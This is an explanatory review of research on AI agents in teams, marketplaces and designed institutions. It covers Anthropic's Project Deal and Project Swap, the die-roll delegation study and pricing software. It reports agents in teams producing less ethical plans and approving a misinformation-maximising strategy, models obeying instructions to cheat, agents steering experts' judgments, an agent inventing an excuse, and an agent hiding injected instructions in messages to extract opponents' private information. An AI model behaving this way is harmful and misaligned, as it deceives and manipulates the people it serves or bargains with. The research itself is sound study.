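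In ten of the tasks, a consultancy of managers, specialists and interns, who emailed one another, had to write a business plan. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. US regulators said the lender Countrywide had pursued that goal through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks went to a software team, whose project manager divided the work among coding agents. One was to recommend news articles when false stories attracted more views, and the other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

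Another model graded the consultancy's plans for business value and for compliance with the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, with both scored from 0 to 1.

| | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
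| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more of the consultancy tasks than teams did, and a refusal counts as perfectly ethical. But refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap between single agents and teams on those tasks. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing which came from teams also rated the teams' plans as less ethical, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

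Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. When a manager splits a job, each agent sees only its own part, and a concern left out of the instructions tends to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical objections, while those preparing financial projections or searching the web mostly did not. If each of five instructions has a 90% chance of preserving an unstated concern, the chance that all five preserve it is only 59%.

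Adding agents should also make it more likely that at least one notices a problem, but that isn't enough if the agent can't stop the work. If five agents each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a problem, at least one would notice it 97% of the time. In the consultancy, agents ignored colleagues who objected, then stopped emailing them. In the software team, one coding agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the colleague who had to approve it did, despite having built a more balanced system itself. The researchers report that simply adding reviewers didn't close the gap. A rule that nobody may release a plan until someone has answered every objection might do better, but they didn't test one.

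Hierarchy itself seems to matter less. Across 90 randomly generated consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, hierarchical ones scored only slightly lower than the others on both business and ethics. But these agents had no reason to compete for power. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* adds managers, elections and open or hidden punishment to a public goods game, so that researchers can study agents that have such a reason.

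Some of the gap may come from search rather than from how agents treat one another. In the sepsis task, teams tried a wider range of methods, and anyone who tries more methods is more likely to find one that is both very cheap and harmful. It would be useful to compare the team with a single agent that drafts as many plans and keeps the most profitable one.

The gap also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in two of the three settings but remained in full for news recommendations. Sonnet 4 showed large gaps. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams of GPT-5-mini did worse at business than a single copy because they often failed to send emails in the right format.

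*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one agent can change a group's decisions if the others have to hear its arguments. The researchers kept the rules the same and replaced one agent in a team of five with a copy trained to argue for cooperation. The team's rate of cooperation with a rival team rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the trained agent could vote but not argue, the rate was 38%. In this game, every agent's argument reached the whole team before the vote. In the consultancy, each agent chose whom to email, so the objectors' arguments were not guaranteed to reach everyone.

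### Small games and copies of one model

Agents in most of these games know the payoffs, see what others did and can rely on perfect enforcement, so the contract gaps that the cooperation-gap theorem depends on rarely arise. The success of contracts in *CoopEval* is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and *CoopEval* suggests this may be partly because the game appears so often in training data.

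Chupilkin and Chen filled each market or group with copies of one model, so a quirk of that model becomes the behaviour of the whole group. Suppose each of three agents has a 60% chance of paying nothing into a fund. If they decide independently, all three pay nothing in 22% of games. If they are copies that always reason alike, all three pay nothing in 60%. *CoopEval* mixed its models, so it is a better guide to open markets. Copies may also cooperate for reasons that would not apply between unrelated agents. In a follow-up study that Tewolde describes, agents generally cooperated more when told that a partner made similar decisions, and a random similarity score had about the same effect as a meaningful one.

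The opposite responses to punishment are a good reason not to use these agents as substitutes for people when designing a human institution. Designing an institution made up of agents is difficult because the agents keep changing. Chen recommends repeating the tests whenever the resources, model, prompt or rule changes. A company can do that with its own agents, but the operator of an open marketplace often doesn't know which models its traders use. It would have to test its rules on many different mixtures of models and keep monitoring the marketplace after launch.

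## Experiments with people whom agents represent

In experiments with people, researchers can check whether an agent's deals match what the person it acted for wanted. They can also test whether people behave differently when an agent acts on their behalf.

### A market for colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let AI agents trade their possessions, including a snowboard, a broken folding bike and a lab-grown ruby. The company gave each volunteer a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Their answers became the instructions for a Claude agent. The agents posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack, and closed deals without consulting the volunteers.

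The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people would hand over the goods, and participants didn't learn which market it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

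In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Afterwards, 46% of the participants surveyed said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents, so this is poor evidence of whether the public would pay.

### What an agent learns in a short interview

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Anthropic saw this as a sign that Claude had modelled his preferences well, but he probably didn't need a second one. The agent apparently lacked information about what he already owned.

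In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices (201 people, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*) each brought in a book to give away. Each had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read, then sent an agent onto a trading floor to swap books with other people's agents. Participants also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with the one the agent had worked out from the chat. The two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order.

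Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though it is less than a quarter of the way from guessing to full agreement.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Suppose Ana brings a thriller and Ben brings a memoir, and each would rather have the other's book. If Ana's agent wrongly concludes that she prefers thrillers, it will refuse a swap that would please them both, however skilfully it negotiates.

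The remedy for this failure is to find out more about the person. Ranking ten books is quick, but the more than 500 items listed in Project Deal would make about 125,000 pairs to compare. Asking about a choice when it comes up would be more practical, but the agents in Project Deal could not do this. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic is considering how often agents should seek guidance during a negotiation, as well as digitally signed documents that set out a user's instructions and goals. A signed document could settle a dispute about what the user asked for, but it would not include anything the user forgot to mention.

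Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that the Project Swap researchers also suggest testing whether an agent has understood its client. Such a test would need many questions. If an agent had to predict ten choices, each between two books, it would get at least seven right 17% of the time by guessing, and only 41% of the time with 61% accuracy. A provider could get a more reliable figure by pooling many clients' results, but that wouldn't show whether Ana's own agent had understood her.

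Asking the client also works only if the answer is really hers. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with a coding agent. At four points they chose between two defensible options, and a secret coin toss determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected without its influence. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian-language news report, adds that analysts who had already stated the opposite view changed their minds in 60% of cases. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned their source.

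The researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences, so an ordinary agent may have less influence. Even so, a client's approval is weak evidence of her wishes if the agent has just argued for the deal. To learn what she values, an agent should ask her before it makes a recommendation.

### What a weaker agent costs

The researchers assigned Opus and Haiku at random in the mixed markets, so they could compare how the same person or item fared under each model.

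| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The typical difference was much smaller, but most prices were also low, with a median of $12. In the real market, the average participant sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At the typical price differences, a Haiku user who traded that much would end up about $14 worse off, slightly more than the median price of an item.

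The price estimates are less certain than the number of deals, because the agents chose their own trading partners. An Opus agent that found keener buyers would get higher prices even if it bargained no better. Anthropic acknowledges that this might exaggerate the effect. The same caution applies to the finding that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, since the items in the two groups may have differed.

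As in the simulated negotiations, the total gain depends mainly on which deals go through. The four markets produced 782 deals. The real one had 186, and the other three averaged 199. Unless the second all-Opus market had well over 200, the mixed markets had at least as many deals as the real one. This suggests that Opus agents mostly took trades that Haiku agents would otherwise have made, and that weaker agents had more effect on who gained than on how much trade took place.

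The researchers also reran each trading floor in Project Swap dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic reports that an agent running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than one running on Haiku, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score was based on the ranking that Claude had drawn up for each person. If the 61% agreement applies to the books that agents traded, the owner would prefer the old book in 39 of every 100 swaps that Claude's ranking counted as improvements. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore not have benefited the people it represented.

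### Why people may not notice

After the four markets in Project Deal closed, participants saw their results from each. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

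These averages are weaker evidence than they appear. If the two ends of the scale stood for the seller and the buyer, a Haiku user who sold one item too cheaply and overpaid for another might rate the deals 3 and 5, which average 4. The satisfaction ratings, which don't have this problem, were 0.22 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants also ranked their four sets of trades from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. So participants did not reliably notice that they had done worse with Haiku, though a larger survey might find that some people do.

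Users of a real marketplace would have less information, because they would see only one set of results. One Haiku agent sold the ruby for $35, and its owner could not have known from that sale alone that an Opus agent would get $65. This is further evidence against Krier's hope that competition will discipline the providers of agents.

Only someone who can see many deals can remedy the inequality between agents. A marketplace could compare the prices that different models get for similar items, as Anthropic did, and publish the results. According to Realtid, the Project Swap researchers suggest that agents may need certification similar to the licensing exams for human brokers and advisers.

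A marketplace could also choose rules that reward bargaining skill less. Several agents wanted the ruby, so the platform could have sold it in the kind of auction described earlier, where each agent does best to bid the most its owner would be willing to pay. The auction would help a weak agent only if it knew that amount, so agents would still need to find out what their owners want.

The gap between agents may be wider outside a company, where the other side can be hostile. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the analysis of the MIT negotiation competition, found that one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages to make opponents reveal private information, Clubic reports. An agent that followed these instructions might reveal its owner's maximum price before bargaining began. Anthropic did not make its market especially competitive, and all the agents in it came from one family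 of models.

Vaccaro also told the Financial Times that agents could give bargaining expertise to people who have never been able to afford a representative. The gap would grow if the best agents went mainly to people who already had the most resources. In Project Deal, the researchers assigned the models at random, so wealth could not affect who got the better agent.

### Asking an agent to be tough

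Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to negotiate hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Sellers who asked for hard negotiation got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for hard negotiation didn't pay less.

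The participants had chosen these instructions themselves, so people who asked for toughness may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed. Project Swap is better evidence on this point because the researchers wrote the instructions. They told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book. Ruthless agents scored only 0.02 more, a sixth of the difference between Opus and Haiku.

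The instructions did change how the agents behaved. According to Clubic, the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. Owners who preferred a considerate agent gave up very little on average, at least among colleagues swapping free books. In the social dilemmas discussed earlier, by contrast, a cooperative agent lost everything it could have gained when its partner defected. How much an owner loses by using a considerate agent probably depends on how much other agents can take from it.

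Instructions may matter more in other settings. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents performed. If so, people could get unequal results even if everyone had the best model.

### Cheating through a machine

The agents in Anthropic's markets occasionally made things up. One agent, arranging for its owner to spend a day with another employee's dog, claimed it had been busy moving into a new home. Nobody stood to gain from this claim. Köbis, Rahwan and their co-workers studied what happens when the owner does gain from a lie.

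*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. A participant watches a die roll in private, reports a number and earns that many US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest participant earns 35 cents on average, while someone who always reports a six earns 60.

The researchers assigned 597 people to report die rolls themselves or have a machine do it. One group gave the machine a rule for each possible roll, such as "if the die shows 3, report 6". A second group chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine. A third group set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

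| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people had the same tasks, but those with a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their rates of honesty were almost the same as in the first experiment.

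Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by how easily people can cheat and still think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. This doesn't fully explain the results, because writing explicit rules also reduced honesty from 95% to about 75%, which the researchers had not expected. Delegation itself may make people more willing to cheat, even when they have to be explicit.

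The 15% figure may overstate the effect of the dial. The dial had seven settings, so if only the most accurate one counted as honest, a participant who turned it at random would appear honest 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used a measure that reflects how much participants cheated, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Neither check rules out careless choices by some participants.

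Most people now instruct AI agents in words. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and a machine agent. By their own account, about 25% asked for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than humans. Independent readers of the instructions put the figure at 40%. By either measure, people requested less cheating in words than with the dial. An instruction such as "make as much money as you can" may still work like a dial set to maximum profit, because it lets the agent choose the method.

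The larger difference was that human agents were much more likely than machines to refuse instructions to cheat. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them to follow instructions. Both humans and machines nearly always obeyed requests for honesty. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. Human agents more often reported the true rolls, although refusing cost them money. The result was the same when the researchers gave each group the instructions meant for the other.

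An organisation that replaces human agents with machines can therefore lose an unwritten check, the refusal of some human agents to cheat. About 15 in 100 participants said they had asked for full cheating. If half of human agents refused such requests, seven or eight of those 15 would get the false reports they wanted, compared with nearly all 15 if a machine obeyed 98% of the time.

These four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. Lying about all ten rolls also gained a participant only about 25 cents, and people might cheat more for larger sums, or take more care over what they asked for. Still, earlier research has linked behaviour in the die-roll task to fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, so the results are probably relevant outside the laboratory.

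### Restoring restraint

Köbis and colleagues tested three messages meant to stop the machines from cheating: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting. They placed each message either in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, or after the participant's own instructions. The messages reduced cheating but often did not eliminate it. The prohibition worked best when it came after the participant's instructions. GPT-4 refused most requests to cheat in all six combinations of message and position, while the newer models were harder to restrain.

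Prohibitions were effective only when they named the particular form of cheating, which makes them hard to use widely. Someone would have to anticipate every way an agent might cheat in every task, and the list would have gaps, as any incomplete contract does. A model trained to recognise and refuse dishonest requests in new situations would cover more cases, as long as a determined owner could not get around the training.

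Designers can also make it harder for owners to avoid knowing what they are asking their agents to do. A seller's software could replace a dial for profit with specific questions, such as whether the agent may invent a rival bidder or a deadline. An owner who said yes would have to acknowledge the lie, and the platform would have a record of the answer. The 75% honesty rate among people who wrote explicit rules suggests this would help, but that some owners would still cheat.

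A marketplace that supplies its own agents could ask these questions and add a prohibition after every user's instructions. It cannot do this with agents that users bring themselves, so it would have to check those agents' verifiable claims and penalise the owner when one is false. The penalty would have to apply even if the owner had asked only for the highest profit, because otherwise owners could avoid punishment, as well as guilt, by giving vague instructions.

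## Experiments with rules designed by learning systems

In the experiments so far, people wrote most of the rules and tried only a few at a time. A learning system can search through many more, but it needs data on how participants react to each one. Testing that many rules on real people would be too slow and expensive, so researchers train programs to imitate them.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) recorded people playing a game under various rules and trained neural networks to imitate them. A separate network then set the rule for the simulated players and adjusted it to win more of their votes. New groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The researchers then fed data from these games back into the simulation for another cycle.

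### A vote on how to share a fund

In the game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. The "head" player always gets 10, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players keep some coins and put the rest into a fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it.

The learned rule was compared with three others. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share of the fund. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player contributed. Suppose the head player contributes 5 of his 10 coins, and the other three players have 2 coins each and contribute both. The 11 coins in the fund grow to 17.6.

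| Rule | Head player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under equal shares, players who contributed nothing still got paid, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule removes the reason to free-ride but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, this head player would end the round with 6.4 coins if he contributed everything and 10 if he contributed nothing. In the experiment, head players facing poorer partners did not raise their contributions as the game went on.

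The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It won 66% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian rule and 55% against the liberal egalitarian rule. This last share was 64.5% when all players had 10 coins, but 47.4%, statistically a tie, in the most unequal games.

Koster and colleagues also trained 61 earlier players for about an hour to act as referees who divided the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the learned rule to the human referees by 62% to 38%, partly because the referees gave poorer players too little credit for generous contributions. The new players did not know which referee was human, and might have voted differently if they had.

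The network trained on votes simulated by a formula. In pilot games, Koster and colleagues had found that the ratio of a person's payout to their coins best predicted their vote, so the formula used this ratio. Under the formula, one extra coin over a game raises the chance of a vote from 50% to 67% for a player with 2 coins a round, but only to 53% for the head player. Winning a poorer player's vote therefore took fewer coins, which may partly explain why the rule was generous to them.

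To test whether it mattered that the first rule was trained on imitations of people, the researchers trained a second rule on simulated players that maximised their own earnings. That rule paid mainly the three poorer players. When real people played under it, the head player soon stopped contributing. If the others have 2 coins each, the fund can then reach only 9.6 coins. That gives each of them 3.2, the same as under the libertarian rule. People preferred the rule trained on imitations of people by 57% to 43%, although the two rules did equally well when everyone started with the same amount.

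### Taxes and payments learned in simulation

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) had earlier trained a tax planner in a simulated economy where agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. The planner set tax rates for seven income brackets and shared the revenue equally. It was trained to maximise total income multiplied by equality, defined as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, an inequality measure that is zero when everyone has the same income. The learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, the best alternative from economic theory. Compared with no tax, they raised equality by 47% and cut total income by 11%.

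Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) reported in a later paper of the same name that the method found the best tax in simpler, one-step economies, where economists can calculate it from theory. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of taxes in the larger economy depends on how the planner measures welfare, and may not hold if agents can respond in ways the simulation leaves out, such as by hiding income.

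Zheng and colleagues then tested a learned tax on people, who played for real money in groups of four. It did better than no tax but only matched the Saez formula, so the 16% lead it had in simulation disappeared. It beat every alternative on a second measure that gave more weight to poorer participants. The human game had no trading, because the researchers could not build a usable interface for it, and the tax schedule no longer changed between periods. People also blocked one another's access to resources, which the simulated agents had not learned to do.

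*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) studied "adaptive mechanism design", in which a planner rewards or penalises learning programs after each move. The planner chooses the amounts by predicting how they will affect what the programs learn next. Programs that began by cooperating a quarter of the time learned to cooperate reliably. In some games cooperation lasted after Baumann switched the planner off, while others needed continuing rewards, though these shrank. This fits the theory, because in some dilemmas no player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, while in a prisoner's dilemma each player does once the rewards stop.

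### Keeping a shared pool alive

In Democratic AI, players received new coins each round regardless of how they had behaved. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a pool that could run out. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a rule allocates units to four players, who keep some as earnings and return the rest to the pool, where it grows by 40%. If the rule gives each player 50 units, they can refill the pool every round by each returning about 36 and keeping about 14.

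The objective was the players' total earnings over 40 rounds. The researchers again trained the network on imitations of people, then tested it on new players, with 40 groups under each rule. When the pool was split equally, players free-rode, and only 5% of groups reached the last round with all four still receiving units. A proportional rule allocated units according to what each player had just returned, so anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. This rule kept 60% of games going, but none with all four players.

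Groups under the learned rule earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, with a Gini coefficient just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The network typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was large.

The researchers turned this pattern into a simple rule. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, where

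w = (pool ÷ 200)²²

When the pool holds 200 units, everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units the rule shares 32% equally, at 180 only 10%, and at 100 almost nothing. In a new experiment, groups under this rule earned about as much as groups under the network, and their earnings were more equal. Groups under a network later retrained on the additional data earned more than groups under the simple rule, but their earnings were again less equal.

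Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand than the retrained network, and were more willing to play under it again. But players under the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked, while players under the network were told only that it aimed to maximise everyone's earnings, so the explanation may account for some of the preference. Withholding it from half the groups under the simple rule would show how much it matters.

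### Rules in words

Language models can write rules that people can read from the start. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar and Saito (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite the rules of a simulated society and kept the versions that scored best. The score, from 0 to 1, combines productivity, survival and conflict. An instruction to be "helpful, harmless, honest" scored 0.249, and rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote knowing the objective scored 0.332. Knowing the objective was evidently not enough to write good rules at the first attempt, which is a reason to search for better ones by repeated revision.

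*Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules found by this kind of search with amendments that agents debate and vote on. The agents are told to consider whether an amendment will improve stability and cooperation when they vote, so their votes partly reflect the researchers' objective. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model revises tax brackets after each simulated year, and the workers are language models with invented biographies. The public goods games gave reason to doubt that such agents behave like real taxpayers.

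*Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) comes closer to real institutions. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money. The study reports that rules written by language models did well on both utility and fairness when applied to real cases. But residents may vote differently if they know that a new rule will count their votes.

### One fund, four objectives

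Suppose one large seller and three small ones pay into a marketplace's fund for joint advertising. The marketplace simulates four rules for sharing the benefits, with these profits after a year:

| Rule | Large seller | Each small seller | Total | Gap | Sellers still paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to payments | 46 | 10 | 76 | 36 | 2 |
| Mostly to small sellers | 20 | 16 | 68 | 4 | 3 |
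| Equal shares | 14 | 12 | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Brief suspension for non-payers | 24 | 14 | 66 | 10 | 4 |

The four measures lead to different rules, and none of them includes the customers. A system that maximises total welfare chooses proportional shares, while one that maximises votes favours the small sellers, who would outvote the large one. A system that minimises the gap between sellers chooses equal shares, even though every seller would earn more if most of the benefit went to the small ones. A system that optimises for sustained cooperation chooses brief suspensions.

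Some of this disagreement comes from counting only the first year. If the total falls to 50 in the second year under proportional shares, because two sellers have stopped paying, but stays at 66 under brief suspensions, then suspensions produce the higher two-year profit, 132 against 126. In the shared-pool experiment, maximising total earnings over 40 rounds similarly rewarded the network for sustaining the pool. Someone therefore has to choose the time horizon as part of the objective.

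With voting, the designer doesn't have to choose between profit and equality, but someone still has to decide who votes and on what. Voting also collects less information than moral graph elicitation, which asks people for their reasons.

### Outvoted minorities and imitated people

Majority voting can also impose large losses on a few people. When the rule changes from proportional shares to one that favours small sellers, the three small sellers gain 18 in total and the large seller loses 26, but the change passes by three votes to one. Koster and colleagues reply that the outvoted player in their game was the richest, and that designers could add protection for minorities to the objective. Their experiment with self-interested simulated players suggests that the richest player did reasonably well partly because he could stop contributing. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as disabled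 customers of a delivery platform, would need a protection that no vote could remove.

Using simulated people to design rules creates a circular problem. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design* that researchers need good models of people to find a good rule, but need data on how people behave under that rule to build the models. One answer is to collect data and retrain repeatedly. *HCMD-zero* (2022) started from a random rule and, after about seven such rounds, produced one that was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

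The shared-pool study gives the best evidence that imitation can work. Its simulated players predicted how people would behave under the simple rule, although their training data included no games played under it. However, all the human players came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and the game stayed the same. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) tests more broadly, using 250 human games across 40 designs that vary features such as group size and the return on contributions. But it draws each simulated player from games with the same options for communication, reward and punishment as the game being simulated, so it does not test how well a simulation predicts the effect of introducing punishment.

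### When participants know the rule

People can also look for ways around a rule. In the tax simulation, agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax. For example, if the tax is 50% on the first 100 of income and 20% above that, someone who earns 100 in each of two periods pays 100 in total, while someone who earns nothing and then 200 pays 70. The learned taxes still did better than the other taxes tested because the planner had been trained against agents that did this, but that training could not cover tricks that were impossible in the simulation.

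The simple pool rule has a loophole too. While the pool is full, each player gets 50 units, whatever they returned before. A player who keeps all 50 gets almost nothing until the pool is nearly full again. If the others refill it in three rounds, this player averages 16.7 units a round, more than the 14.3 that an honest player can keep. If they take four rounds, the average falls to 12.5. Players were told in the instructions that a full pool meant units for everyone, yet groups did well, so either few people noticed the loophole or few used it.

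AI agents might exploit a learned rule more than people would. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) argues that markets of language-model agents may need stricter guarantees against manipulation than human markets, because the agents can find strategies that people would miss. Koster and colleagues tested the effect of experience in the pool game by having groups play three games in a row. Groups under the retrained network earned more than groups under the proportional rule each time the two were compared, and their earnings grew from the first game to the third. But these players had never read how the network worked. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know a rule will be trained on their behaviour may act differently to influence the result, and that the method doesn't guarantee protection against this.

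Publishing a rule makes it easier to game, but people who cannot find out why they received less have little chance to challenge the decision. Designers have tried to keep learned rules simple enough to explain. The Democratic AI network had no memory, so the researchers could draw its whole rule as a chart of contributions and shares. The simple pool rule is even easier to explain because it can be described in a few sentences, and it reduced players' earnings little or not at all. A marketplace would probably make the best use of a learning system by letting it find a pattern, writing the pattern down as a rule, and testing the written rule again on people who have read it.

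A popular, readable rule can still lack legitimacy. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that training on votes captures only a limited form of democracy, one without deliberation or elected leaders. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to decide which policies to adopt.

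## Evidence from deployed systems

In real markets, researchers can't randomly assign pricing software to sellers the way they can assign rules to players in a game. Sellers choose when to adopt it, often because something else about their business is changing. A field study therefore needs a comparison that separates the effect of the software from the effect of whatever led sellers to adopt it.

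### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these reports to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from breaks, or abrupt changes, in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if its largest breaks on at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other (Clark and Ershov, 2023, in an article of the same title). About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

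A station might adopt the software because a new housing estate was bringing it more customers, in which case its margin would have risen anyway. To avoid this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology at all its stations, and that decision doesn't depend on new housing near one of them. On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

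Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software only forecast demand better, isolated stations should have gained too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them adopted the software, by almost 40% relative to areas where none had.

These figures changed as the researchers revised their method. In the 2020 working paper, Assad and co-workers put the rise in margins in two-station markets at 28%. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) put it at 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, which adds €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. In that draft, they used three measures of behaviour instead of four and counted 30% of stations as adopters. In every version, margins rose only where all the competitors had adopted, so this pattern is more reliable than any one percentage.

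Where all stations adopted, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. In the earlier two-seller market, cutting the price from 6 to 5.90 was profitable because the cheaper seller took every customer. If the rival matches the cut within minutes, the two go back to splitting the customers and each earns 158 instead of 160, so the cut loses money almost from the start. A fixed rule to match every cut would have the same effect without any learning.

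It isn't certain that the German software learned. Vendors say it uses machine learning and that most clients let it run without human intervention, but they disclose little about how it works. The 2021 draft found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in an area had adopted, which is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut. But most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data ended in December 2018, so for most of them this finding rests on roughly six months of higher margins.

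A brand that introduced the software might also have changed its pricing policy, and the method would attribute the effects of both changes to the software. Another change of policy would not easily explain why margins rose only where every competitor had adopted, though. The researchers also couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same product. A shared vendor could have coordinated their prices, whereas separate programs would have had to arrive at high prices on their own, as in the laboratory studies. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software to find out. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any vendor or petrol brand.

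### Online merchants and landlords

Software that follows fixed rules can also raise prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares online merchants' prices before and after they start using repricing tools, which change prices automatically. At first, adopters cut their prices by 17% on average, and market prices fell by 10%.

Pricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a merchant adopted one. If this rise followed the earlier fall in the same market, a price of 100 would drop to about 90 and then rise to about 101. The study's model suggests that prices could go much higher if more merchants used resetting, but the price cycles it produces were still rare in the study's data.

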